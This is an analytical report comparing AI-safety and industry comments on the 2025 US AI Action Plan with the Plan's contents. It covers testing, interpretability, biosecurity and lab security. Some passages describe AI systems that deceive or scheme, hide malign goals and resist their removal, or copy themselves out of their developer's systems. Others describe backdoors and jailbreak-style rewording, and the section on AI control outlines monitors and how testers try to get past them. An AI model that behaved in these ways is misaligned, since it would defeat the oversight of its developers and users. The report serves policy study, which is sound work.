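# Safety organizations' proposals for the 2025 US AI Action Plan and what the Plan adopted

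## The White House request for comments and the Plan that followed

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the Plan) on 23 July 2025. It sets out what the Trump administration intended federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence, from permits for data centers to export controls on chips. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had first asked the public for proposals and received more than ten thousand responses. Respondents included nonprofits that work on AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from advanced AI systems, and companies that build those systems.

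Four areas recur in the safety proposals: research into how AI models work inside, government testing of the strongest models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and the security of AI companies against theft and sabotage. The Plan includes all four, but they were already part of federal policy before Donald Trump returned to office, so their inclusion alone does not show that anyone in the White House took an idea from a submission.

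A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but where the frontier begins is a matter of choice. In 2023, President Biden's administration drew a similar line based on the amount of computation used to train a model. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 directs agencies to draw it based on a model's cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Plan uses the word "frontier" many times but does not define it.

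*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in software. *Interpretability* is research that explains a model's outputs by its internal workings. Because developers train these systems rather than writing their rules by hand, experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (White House, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*CAISI*), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, evaluates frontier models in partnership with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory in the Department of Commerce.

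### Federal policy before the Plan

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where a statute gives the president that power, and for the order's strongest provision Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

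The reporting duty applied at first to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department could later change those thresholds. Along with weapons and hacking risks, the order's definition of a risky model covered the risk that a system might evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies had to tell the government what they were doing, but the reporting provision did not require them to get approval to train or release a model.

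The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which Biden issued on 24 October 2024, made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing of frontier models before and after release. The institute was to seek access to at least two unreleased models within 180 days and to examine whether they could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts on their own. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy were to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

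NSM-25 also covers the other three areas. Biden made it policy to protect American AI companies' intellectual property and infrastructure from foreign intelligence services. He told agencies to support new algorithms for screening orders of synthetic DNA and to prioritize research on AI safety, listing interpretability as the first example.

The previous administration had already appealed to national strength, arguing in its memorandum that testing infrastructure would be essential "to preserving United States AI leadership". A nonprofit that told the Trump White House in March 2025 that evaluations serve American leadership was therefore repeating that argument, perhaps knowingly.

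Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded many other actions. He left NSM-25 in force until 5 June 2026, when he replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its status in the meantime was awkward, because Biden had issued it to carry out one section of the revoked order, and Trump soon ordered a review of everything done under that order. But a presidential memorandum on all four areas was still formally in effect while officials wrote the Plan. Where the Plan resembles a submission, it may therefore have drawn on NSM-25 rather than the submission.

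### The order for a plan, and the Request

Three days after the revocation, on 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Section 2 states that US policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to submit an action plan for achieving this. They were also to review all actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that stood in the way of the policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. Apart from the title of Biden's order, the text does not contain the words "safe" or "safety".

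On 6 February 2025, the National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025; "the Request") on OSTP's behalf, with public comments due by 15 March. OSTP asked which "priority policy actions" would sustain American AI dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. It also wrote that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate". This criticism of the last attempt at compulsory testing or reporting gave anyone planning to propose such measures a reason to describe them as something other than a restraint on industry.

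Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages, in type no smaller than 12 point. Every response had to state that the government might reuse its contents in the Plan and related documents "without attribution". The Plan's footnotes cite statutes, executive orders and government publications, but no submissions. This makes the origin of the Plan's ideas hard to trace, though a reader can compare its wording and content with the submissions and check what was already policy.

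OSTP invited comment on "any relevant AI policy topic" and gave about twenty examples. Most concern growth, including chips, data centers, energy, open-source development, procurement, and workforce. Safety organizations could fit their proposals under several of the topics, including cybersecurity, "risks, regulation and governance", "technical and safety standards", and "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs", which is closely related to interpretability. The list doesn't mention biology, so groups that wanted checks on DNA orders had to propose them under risks or national security, or as a separate topic.

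### Who answered

NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, collected the responses and published 10,068 of them after removing duplicates and submissions that did not address the Request. Few of them bear on safety policy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank on science and technology policy, analyzed the whole set in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?*, published on 29 April 2025. IFP counted 9,313 submissions from individuals, about 93% of the total. Around 95% of those concerned copyright, and many of these discussed AI's effects on artists. Over 90% of the individuals' submissions were extremely short and, in IFP's judgment, without substance, and about 40% were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym.

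IFP counted 721 responses from organizations, while the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755. They probably sorted the responses differently. The two analyses seem to agree on which responses came from private individuals, since subtracting IFP's 9,313 individuals from the 10,068 published responses leaves exactly 755. But IFP's 721 covers only the submissions "most likely to contain substantive policy ideas", and the IAPP's 755 includes academics. Either count leaves some 700 documents to compare with the Plan.

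IFP then used AI to extract 4,784 individual recommendations from the submissions and sorted them into 20 topics. One recommendation could fall under several topics, so the figures below overlap.

| Topic in IFP's database | Recommendations | Share of 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |

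IFP's "evidence of risks" topic includes calls for standard test suites and outside auditors, incident reporting, interpretability research, and full funding for a hub of experts such as the AI Safety Institute. "Security" includes research on protecting model weights, security standards for frontier developers, and compulsory red-teaming. This topic has 721 recommendations, which coincidentally matches the number of organizations IFP counted. Safety was thus not a fringe subject among the recommendations, though developers tended to avoid evidence of risks and wrote about infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad.

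IFP gave no error rate for the AI extraction, and its topics are broad. A demand that companies submit to testing and a request for grants to study testing can fall under the same label, although only the first would impose obligations on companies. The table is therefore a fair guide to what commenters raised, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them supported any particular measure.

The volume of comments also did not decide what went into the Plan. Nearly nine in ten submissions were about copyright, but the IAPP observed that the Plan does not mention it. Trump did address copyright in his speech at the launch. The IAPP also found that only a few organizations had asked for action against "woke AI", which the White House made a priority.

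### What kind of document the Plan is

The Plan is 28 pages long, including the cover and contents. Michael Kratsios, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology; David Sacks, Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; and Marco Rubio, Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs, signed the introduction. In January, Trump had given their three offices the task of developing the Plan.

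In its introduction, the Plan describes AI as a race that the United States must win and compares it to the space race. It also names three principles that apply throughout. The first two are that American workers should benefit and that AI systems should be free of ideological bias. The third is to keep advanced technology from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors" and to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". This third principle is the closest the introduction comes to a safety policy, and it is mostly about other people misusing or stealing AI.

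The Plan then sets out three "pillars", on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. They have 30 headings in total, none of which contains the word "safety". Of the topics that matter to safety organizations, interpretability, the science of evaluation and the protection of AI companies come under innovation, while biosecurity and testing for national security risks come under diplomacy and security. CAISI has tasks in all three pillars.

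Under each heading, the Plan briefly describes a problem or an opportunity and then lists "Recommended Policy Actions". Hujber, writing for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, put the total at over 90. Many of the actions have a named lead agency, some have several, and some have none. Some are also more binding than others. In one place the White House would "require" something of institutions that receive federal money, while elsewhere agencies are to "convene", "support", "explore" or "consider". The Plan has no budget and almost no deadlines. Several actions begin with "invest" or "prioritize", but none of them specifies an amount.

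The Plan has no legal force. The IAPP called it an advisory document, like any major OSTP report, with no direct authority over what the government does. An agency that ignored a recommendation would not break any rule, though it might well displease the White House. Companies would have nothing to comply with until an agency acted under its existing powers.

The White House released three executive orders along with the Plan, and these do bind agencies, within the limits of presidential power. "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" corresponds to the Plan's recommendation that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias. "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" corresponds to the opening section of the Plan's second pillar, and "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" corresponds to the opening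 section of the third.

None of these orders covers interpretability, the evaluation of frontier models, DNA screening or the security of AI companies. On those subjects agencies received recommendations, and the money and authority to carry them out had to come from elsewhere. The IAPP noted at the time that NIST, which the White House relied on for much of the work, had already had its staff and budget cut.

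## What safety groups and developers asked for, and how survival is judged

Ten submissions from March 2025 give a fair picture of the range of requests that AI developers and safety-minded nonprofits made to the White House. Four came from industry: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum. The other six came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists, the Institute for Progress, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Center for AI Policy. There were 10,068 published responses, about 700 of them from organizations, so these ten can't show how common each request was.

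### The ten submissions

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sent its submission on 6 March, nine days before the deadline. Anthropic (2025) expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work through complex tasks on their own for days or weeks. Many of its requests follow from that forecast, which would leave the government little time to learn how to test such systems or to help protect the companies that build them.

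OpenAI and Google put more weight on freedom from regulation. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study of the responses, quotes OpenAI's warning about a "patchwork of regulations" and Google's request that federal law override state laws on frontier models. Google was willing to support model cards, short documents describing a model, if companies could keep their trade secrets.

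All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose other members at the time were Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It works mainly on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Its *FMF Response* (2025) supports more government work on measuring what models can do, and testing by government experts before and after release, as long as companies take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Google thus backed government testing through the Forum, regardless of what their own submissions emphasized.

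*Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), from the research nonprofit Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, aims to build trust in American AI, deny foreign adversaries advanced computing technology, and prepare the government for changing capabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, made 26 recommendations, from safeguards against weapons of mass destruction to vocational training. The Institute for Progress (2025), the think tank that later analyzed all the responses, mostly works on speeding up science and building. It wanted faster data center construction and research to make AI more reliable and secure.

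Scientists from the atomic bomb project founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945. Its *Securing American AI Leadership* proposes a plan for "innovation, adoption, and trust". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological threats, is included in the comparison because the Plan has a section on biosecurity. The Center for AI Policy lobbied in Washington for binding rules on the most powerful models.

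The table sets out the main requests and reasons of the eight respondents with the broadest agendas.

| Respondent | Main requests | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Government capacity to test powerful models; better security at AI companies; tighter chip export controls; 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | AI is a national asset that adversaries will try to steal or match |
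| OpenAI | Federal law in place of differing state laws; room for both open and closed models | A patchwork of rules would cost America its lead |
| Google | Federal override of state laws on frontier models; rules that vary with the risk of each use | Fragmented rules would slow development |
| Frontier Model Forum | Research on measurement and risk management; voluntary testing; work with foreign testing institutes | AI's benefits depend on managing security and public safety risks |
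| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Standards for security and reliability; chip controls; government evaluations | People adopt AI they trust, and rivals must not catch up |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A stronger AI Safety Institute; help with company security; DNA screening; reform of permits | National security, human flourishing and competitiveness |
| Federation of American Scientists | Measures for innovation, adoption and trust | American leadership and economic growth |
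| Institute for Progress | Quick permits in return for security commitments; ambitious research projects; a fast evaluation capacity | Private firms underinvest in security and reliability |

### Safety proposals in the language of national strength

*Reframing* means presenting a safety proposal as a way to achieve national security, competitiveness or faster adoption, rather than as protection against catastrophe. A February 2025 post on an online forum openly recommended this. Its writer doubted that the new administration would be receptive to safety proposals, but thought a submission would take little effort and was especially worth trying if it tied safety to American leadership and competitiveness.

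Most of the ten fit that advice, though it was hardly necessary because Trump's January order and the Request had already set the terms. Respondents with no safety program used the same vocabulary. Just Security, an online publication on law and national security, compared submissions from groups as different as Business Roundtable and the News/Media Alliance and described them all as advice on advancing American technological leadership.

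Americans for Responsible Innovation followed the order most literally. It sorted its recommendations under the order's three aims, with nine for national security, eight for human flourishing and nine for economic competitiveness. MacKenzie's press release, *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda*, presented the comment as support for the administration's "key objectives". The group asked for a stronger AI Safety Institute in two separate recommendations, with a different argument in each. Under national security, the institute was to keep the White House informed about biological and cyber dangers. Under competitiveness, it was to help keep American AI more reliable than China's, and the group cited a new Chinese counterpart as the competition.

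Anthropic divided its proposals between national security and prosperity, and urged the government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset". The company normally introduces itself as an AI safety and research company, but in its submission to OSTP it called itself "a leading frontier AI model developer". The word "safety" appears in the ten-page submission only in the names of institutes and of one report in a footnote.

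Anthropic told OSTP that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It wrote that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence of them, and that officials would first need the capacity to produce and weigh such evidence. An official who read only the headings and bullet points of its submission could easily miss that a leading developer had accepted compulsory testing in principle.

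The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy adapted its proposals to the administration's cost-cutting as well as its nationalism. It asked for specialized skills in government "rather than headcount". It was also willing to give up the AI Safety Institute's name and home agency, as long as the government kept a central office for evaluations and standards. It wrote that officials could create this "Center of Excellence" by restructuring, moving or replacing the institute.

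The Institute for Progress argued that because AI companies race each other, a company that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind one that doesn't. It called this a market failure and proposed that the government offer faster permits to companies that accept security commitments. Companies would then get something in return for their spending on safety.

Submissions on biology usually described AI's benefits before its risks. NTI's biosecurity program, in its 14 March submission (NTI, 2025), described what AI could do for vaccines, therapeutics and the economy before discussing accidental or deliberate releases of dangerous organisms.

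Even with the reframing, Americans for Responsible Innovation still wrote about catastrophic risks, such as super-pandemic weapons and attacks that could wreck the power grid. But most of the dangers that it and Anthropic raised involve a human enemy, such as a terrorist or a hostile state. The possibility that an AI system might escape human control got much less space. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentioned it in part of a sentence in the introduction. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy listed "model deception, scheming, and situational awareness" as something NIST should learn to test for, in a sub-item of its third goal. (*Scheming* means that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Reframing therefore probably changed which risks officials read about first, even where the requests stayed the same.

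### Groups that argued from catastrophe or asked for limits

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in general), compared such systems to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. It warned in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) that "we will all be dead" if companies rush ahead.

ControlAI asked Congress to turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator with the power to license developers. A company would need a license to train any model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Biden's order had set a threshold ten times higher and only required companies to report. Large data centers would need a second kind of license, and developers building applications on a licensed model would need a third. The regulator would also ban superintelligence and AI systems that improve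 other AI systems.

Even ControlAI made concessions to its audience. It proposed renaming the body the AI *Security* Institute, argued that narrower AI tools could sustain American dominance, and invited Trump to negotiate an international agreement that would be "the biggest deal in human history".

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a well-known 2023 open letter on AI risk, went much further in reframing its requests. Jason Van Beek, who had advised the Republican Senate leader John Thune for twenty years, was the lead author of its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025). The institute asked for a moratorium on AI systems that could escape human control and for mandatory off-switches on all advanced systems. It put both requests under the heading of protecting the presidency from "an out-of-control AI or rival authority".

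The institute gave similar justifications for its other proposals. It wanted to ban AI with superhuman powers of persuasion because Trump's order called for systems free of "engineered social agendas". It proposed a whistleblower program for reporting signs of lost control over AI, which people could also use to report ideological bias. It wanted export controls on the most dangerous models, with no exemption for open release, which it considered a "free giveaway" to adversaries. It also wanted companies to report critical security incidents within 72 hours.

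A month later, in *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk on the coming Plan, the institute's policy director accused AI companies of exaggerating by presenting regulation as surrender to China (Brakel, 2025). His colleagues had also invoked foreign adversaries, but to argue for regulation.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organized a short public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later, its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, used different language. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* has three pillars, "nonproliferation, deterrence, and competitiveness". They come from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by the center's founder Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang. The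 fund asked for tracking of advanced chips, offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals' riskiest AI projects, and stronger reporting requirements for American developers. It also suggested that the AI Safety Institute might turn to enforcing export controls.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, said plainly that it believes AI poses an existential danger. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* covers coordination with China, limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and American technological leadership. MIRI said its recommendations would improve policy whatever a reader thought about the risk of extinction.

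METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, was just as frank but asked for less. In its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), METR said that AI systems will plausibly acquire "unintended and/or malign goals", hide them, and resist attempts to remove them. It recommended, among other things, that the government lead the creation of narrow formal standards for measurement and help companies improve their security and internal controls.

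The reasons a group gave did not determine how much it asked for. METR gave an alarming reason for fairly modest measures, while the Future of Life Institute asked for a moratorium in patriotic language. Mixed cases like these are more informative about the effect of reframing. If a modest, reframed proposal got into the Plan and a demanding, unreframed one did not, either the wording or the burden on industry could explain the difference.

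### What the Harvard study found

Carvão and his coauthors attempted a broader comparison in a June 2025 working paper, which Harvard released without formal review. They read 45 submissions closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They also used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify all 10,068 responses by type of institution and view of AI.

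The model labeled each response with up to two of six "worldviews". *Accelerationists* want speed and little regulation. *Responsible AI advocates* stress fairness, documentation and accountability, and *open AI innovators* want models and data that anyone can use. *Safety advocates* prioritize preventing long-term and catastrophic harm. *Public interest AI* covers rights, equity and public welfare, and *national security hawks* treat AI as a strategic asset against rivals.

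Before the full run, the researchers compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models gave the same label about 99% of the time for type of institution and about 85% for worldview. The researchers chose Gemini because it was much cheaper. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with human readers, since two models can make the same mistake. The researchers then corrected a few labels by hand. Gemini filtered out 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and 9,318 from "civil society", a category that included private individuals.

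Carvão and colleagues found little safety advocacy from industry, with Anthropic the notable exception. They classed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, and IBM and Microsoft as responsible AI advocates. They also classed Intel as a safety advocate, but the requests they quote from Intel concern secure hardware and data privacy. These are ordinary computer security measures and don't fit the study's definition of safety advocacy very well.

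The finding seems right about what companies wrote in their own names, but it leaves out the Frontier Model Forum, which is not among the 45. The Forum asked for tests of catastrophic risks on behalf of Anthropic and five other large companies. The study also makes Anthropic look somewhat more demanding than it was. It says the company advocated mandatory evaluations, although Anthropic made that requirement conditional on evidence. It also quotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but the copy of the submission that Anthropic published says the theft could "significantly harm" the regime.

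The classification is also likely to miss some safety groups that followed the forum writer's advice to reframe their proposals. The researchers told the model to infer a writer's underlying priorities, but also to label a comment "national security hawk" if it emphasized American leadership in the context of international competition. A thoroughly reframed safety proposal would meet that test. The lists of typical phrases overlap too, with "containment" given for both safety advocates and national security hawks. The model could assign two labels, so it might still have caught the safety content, and the researchers describe Anthropic as both a safety advocate and a national security hawk.

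The close reading doesn't fill that gap either, because its 45 respondents include only one of the six nonprofits and universities compared here, the Center for AI Policy. The study's account of civil society therefore draws mostly on groups concerned with discrimination, privacy and democratic accountability, which makes the study a better guide to the companies than to the safety organizations.

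### Grading what survived

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists interpretability, evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the Plan's priorities. A list of topics like this can overstate the safety organizations' success, because a topic can survive after the proposal about it has lost most of its content.

A proposal *survives* if it appears in the Plan's text, and it can survive to varying degrees. For example, a group might ask the government to require companies to test new models for deception, so that humans stay in control of them. The White House could respond in five ways.

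| Grade | What the Plan would do in this case |
|---|---|
| Adopted in substance | Tell an agency to require the tests, for that reason |
| Adopted with weaker force | Tell an agency to encourage the tests |
| Adopted for a different purpose | Require the tests in order to expose foreign tampering |
| Absent | Contain nothing about such tests |
| Contradicted | Tell agencies to remove any such requirement |

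Each grade covers one request, because the same submission can do well on chips and badly on testing. A request gets two grades if the White House changed both its force and its purpose. Missing funding lowers a grade only if money was the point of the request, because the Plan has no budget for anything.

"Absent" means only that a proposal does not appear in the Plan. An agency might still adopt it on its own authority. NITRD, the office that collected the submissions, announced that it would also consider them when it updated the government's strategic plan for AI research.

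Purpose is the hardest part to grade, because a respondent's stated reason may differ from its private one. The grade has to rest on the stated reason, since only that is on paper. This favors reframed proposals, whose high grades are therefore partly a result of the scale. For example, Anthropic and METR both asked the government to help AI companies improve their security. Anthropic's reason was theft and misuse by adversaries, while METR also had in mind AI systems with goals of their own. If the White House adopted the measure to keep out foreign spies, Anthropic's request would count as adopted in substance and METR's as adopted at least partly for a different purpose, even though the government would have done the same thing in both cases.

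A high grade also does not show that a submission influenced the Plan. For example, Anthropic asked the administration to make the "collection and analysis of adversarial AI development" a top intelligence priority, to provide early warning and support export controls. The Plan recommends that agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. It assigns this task jointly to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and OSTP.

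This is close to what Anthropic wanted. The White House gave national security as its reason, though it did not promise to make the item a *top* priority and placed it under a heading on AI adoption. "Adopted in substance" seems a fair label, though a stricter reader could choose "weaker force".

Other groups made requests similar to Anthropic's. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the Director of National Intelligence to assess adversaries' computing resources, talent flows and leaders' intentions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for more intelligence on "foreign frontier AI capabilities", which is closer to the Plan's wording than Anthropic's phrase. Officials could also have reached the idea without any submission, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed much of Washington by releasing its R1 model in January 2025.

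Biden's memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, is another possible source, but the request in its public text is not quite the same. Biden directed the National Security Council staff and the Director of National Intelligence to review the country's intelligence priorities, so that agencies would get better at identifying foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry. Those threats come from spies who target American companies, whereas Anthropic's request and the Plan covered what foreign developers were building. The memorandum also has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, which may well be closer to what Anthropic asked for. Officials drafting the Plan could have read the annex, and Anthropic recommended the memorandum to them in its submission as a guide to buying AI for national security.

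The recommendation therefore has at least four possible origins, and readers cannot tell from the texts which is the true one. An unusual detail, such as a specific threshold or a new kind of office, would be stronger evidence of influence if it appeared in one submission and in the Plan but not in earlier policy. A call for more intelligence on a rival's technology is too ordinary to be evidence of that kind.

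## Research on interpretability, control and robustness

In their proposals on interpretability, control and robustness, safety organizations mostly asked for public money and asked little of AI companies. The White House gave the subject its own heading in the Plan, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", and assigned the work to named agencies without saying how much they should spend.

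### What the research tries to do

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and puts them through many layers of calculation before it produces a word. Anyone with the model's weights can record every number, but the numbers are unlabeled. *Interpretability* researchers look for patterns in them that match something a person can recognize, such as a concept or a step in a calculation. They can then alter a pattern and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

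The methods also work on models that don't handle language. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers found concepts inside AlphaZero, a program with superhuman skill at chess and Go, and taught them to chess grandmasters. Other scientists extracted tens of thousands of features from Evo 2, a biology model, and began searching them for new insights into genomics.

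*AI control* means keeping a system within set limits even if nobody trusts it. Developers assume that a model might try to do something they have forbidden, and set up safeguards so that it would fail or get caught. They might restrict the files and tools it can reach, have a weaker but more trusted model check its actions, or require a person's approval for risky steps. A team can test these safeguards by playing the part of a hostile model and trying to get past them. Control doesn't require understanding the model's internals, so it can be useful while interpretability is still immature.

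*Adversarial robustness* is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone is trying to make it fail. An attacker may word a request so that a chatbot gives instructions it would normally refuse to give. Someone with access to the training data may add examples that create a *backdoor*, or trojan, which makes the finished model misbehave whenever its input contains a secret trigger. The Institute for Progress warned OSTP that there was no reliable way to detect backdoors in openly released models. An interpretability tool that could find backdoors would also improve robustness.

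### The case for public money

The Institute for Progress addressed why taxpayers should fund this research when AI companies were already spending enormous sums. It argued that what the money buys matters more than the total. In its view, companies had concentrated on commercial uses, while robustness, interpretability, verification and security had fallen behind. It pointed to earlier cases in which federal money had shaped a technology, including solar power, the early internet and the Human Genome Project, the public effort to map human DNA.

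The institute also argued that more reliable American models would attract customers around the world. If that is right, companies already have a reason to pay for the research. But one company probably can't keep most of the benefit, because a published method for reading a model's internals helps its competitors too. A purely commercial market would then fund less of this research than the public would want.

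Some private money goes into interpretability research. Anthropic described itself to OSTP as building "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems. Tom McGrath, one of Bau's coauthors, helped found Goodfire, a startup that develops interpretability techniques. Public funding would add to this research and could pay for work that companies have little reason to publish.

### Who asked, and for what

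None of the groups that asked for this research named a sum. They were more specific about agencies.

The Federation of American Scientists made the most detailed proposal, a National Initiative for AI Explainability modeled on the Human Genome Project. Companies, universities and agencies would map the inner workings of advanced AI systems. (*Explainability* is a broader term than interpretability and also covers explanations for a system's users.) The president would launch the initiative by executive order, and OSTP would coordinate it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would lead the science because it had run the Explainable AI program from 2017 to 2021. NIST would develop standards, the National Science Foundation would fund academics, and the Department of Energy would contribute computing power.

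The Federation of American Scientists wanted much of the research to be open, with shared models, datasets and tools. It also proposed "common tasks", standard problems that research teams could compete on and use to compare results. It wanted the administration to seek "consistent, multi-year federal funding" from Congress to pay for this. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a more detailed memo from the federation, also asked for research agreements between agencies and interpretability experts, and for a preference for interpretable AI in federal purchasing.

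The Institute for Progress also used the Human Genome Project as a model, but wanted defense agencies to act more like customers. Military and intelligence agencies would first describe the kinds of interpretability they needed. The government would then offer prizes for new techniques and make an *advance market commitment*, a promise to buy tools that didn't yet exist if they met its criteria. The institute thought researchers might be close to theoretical breakthroughs and that existing grant programs were too modest.

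The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked for research on security and reliability more broadly. Its five priority areas don't name interpretability, but one, on how language models learn and reason, partly overlaps with it. Another includes a typical concern of AI control, preventing "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's systems. The institute also wanted a broader version of TrojAI, an intelligence research program on backdoors, and research centers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories to work on explainability and resistance to attack.

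It was unusually precise about how officials should set priorities. OSTP would list critical AI security technologies in the government's annual memorandum on research priorities and in the next national research strategy. Agencies would then draw up roadmaps with milestones, timelines and resource requirements.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made no separate request for interpretability research. Its closest request was for a stronger AI Safety Institute with enough money to attract top technical talent and take the lead in the science of reliability. The group argued that businesses would fully embrace AI only once it could reliably avoid major errors.

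Bau and colleagues devoted their whole submission to interpretability. The four researchers, from Northeastern University, Goodfire, the nonprofit lab Transluce and MIT, asked for sustained funding through several agencies, including DARPA, and for dedicated computing resources. They also wanted NIST to set up a working group on interpretability and control standards. They argued on competitive grounds, comparing American AI companies with closed models to AOL, which once controlled internet access for millions of people and lost out to companies that made the open web understandable.

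They also pointed out that money alone would not let outsiders study a model's internals. Outsiders also need to see the model's calculations, and most leading American developers kept their models closed. As of March 2025, work on interpreting "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps, therefore focused on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The researchers proposed a common technical standard based on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system that lets outsiders run their own code alongside a model without copying its weights. Bau directs that project, so he had an interest in the recommendation, but this doesn't weaken the point about access.

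In its analysis of the submissions, IFP found similar recommendations from other respondents, who wanted to use DARPA funding and that of its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, to make AI more robust, reliable, explainable and secure. The White House later ordered something close to this. IFP did not say how many such recommendations there were, and it had submitted a similar proposal itself, so its finding shows only that the idea was being proposed.

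Anthropic doesn't seem to have asked for research on interpretability, control or robustness. Anthropic (2025) gave OSTP four recommendations on government testing and eight on the security of AI companies, but did not request money for interpretability in any of them. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary on an online forum, lists six areas, none of which is this research. The nearest request is for a government study of the security requirements that might be needed to keep "sufficient control over" highly agentic models, which act on their own over many steps.

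In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the day the Plan came out, Anthropic commended the White House for prioritizing research on interpretability, control and robustness. It also wrote that many of the Plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. The recommendation to prioritize this research probably came from another source.

### What the White House wrote

The White House wrote in the Plan that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood". It said that behavior experts can't explain is hard to predict, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake". Fundamental breakthroughs, it said, could let the government use AI more fully for national security.

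The Institute for Progress had made nearly the same argument in March. It wrote that AI's unreliability was holding back its military deployment, because the systems' decisions were opaque, they behaved unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions, and sophisticated enemies could exploit their flaws.

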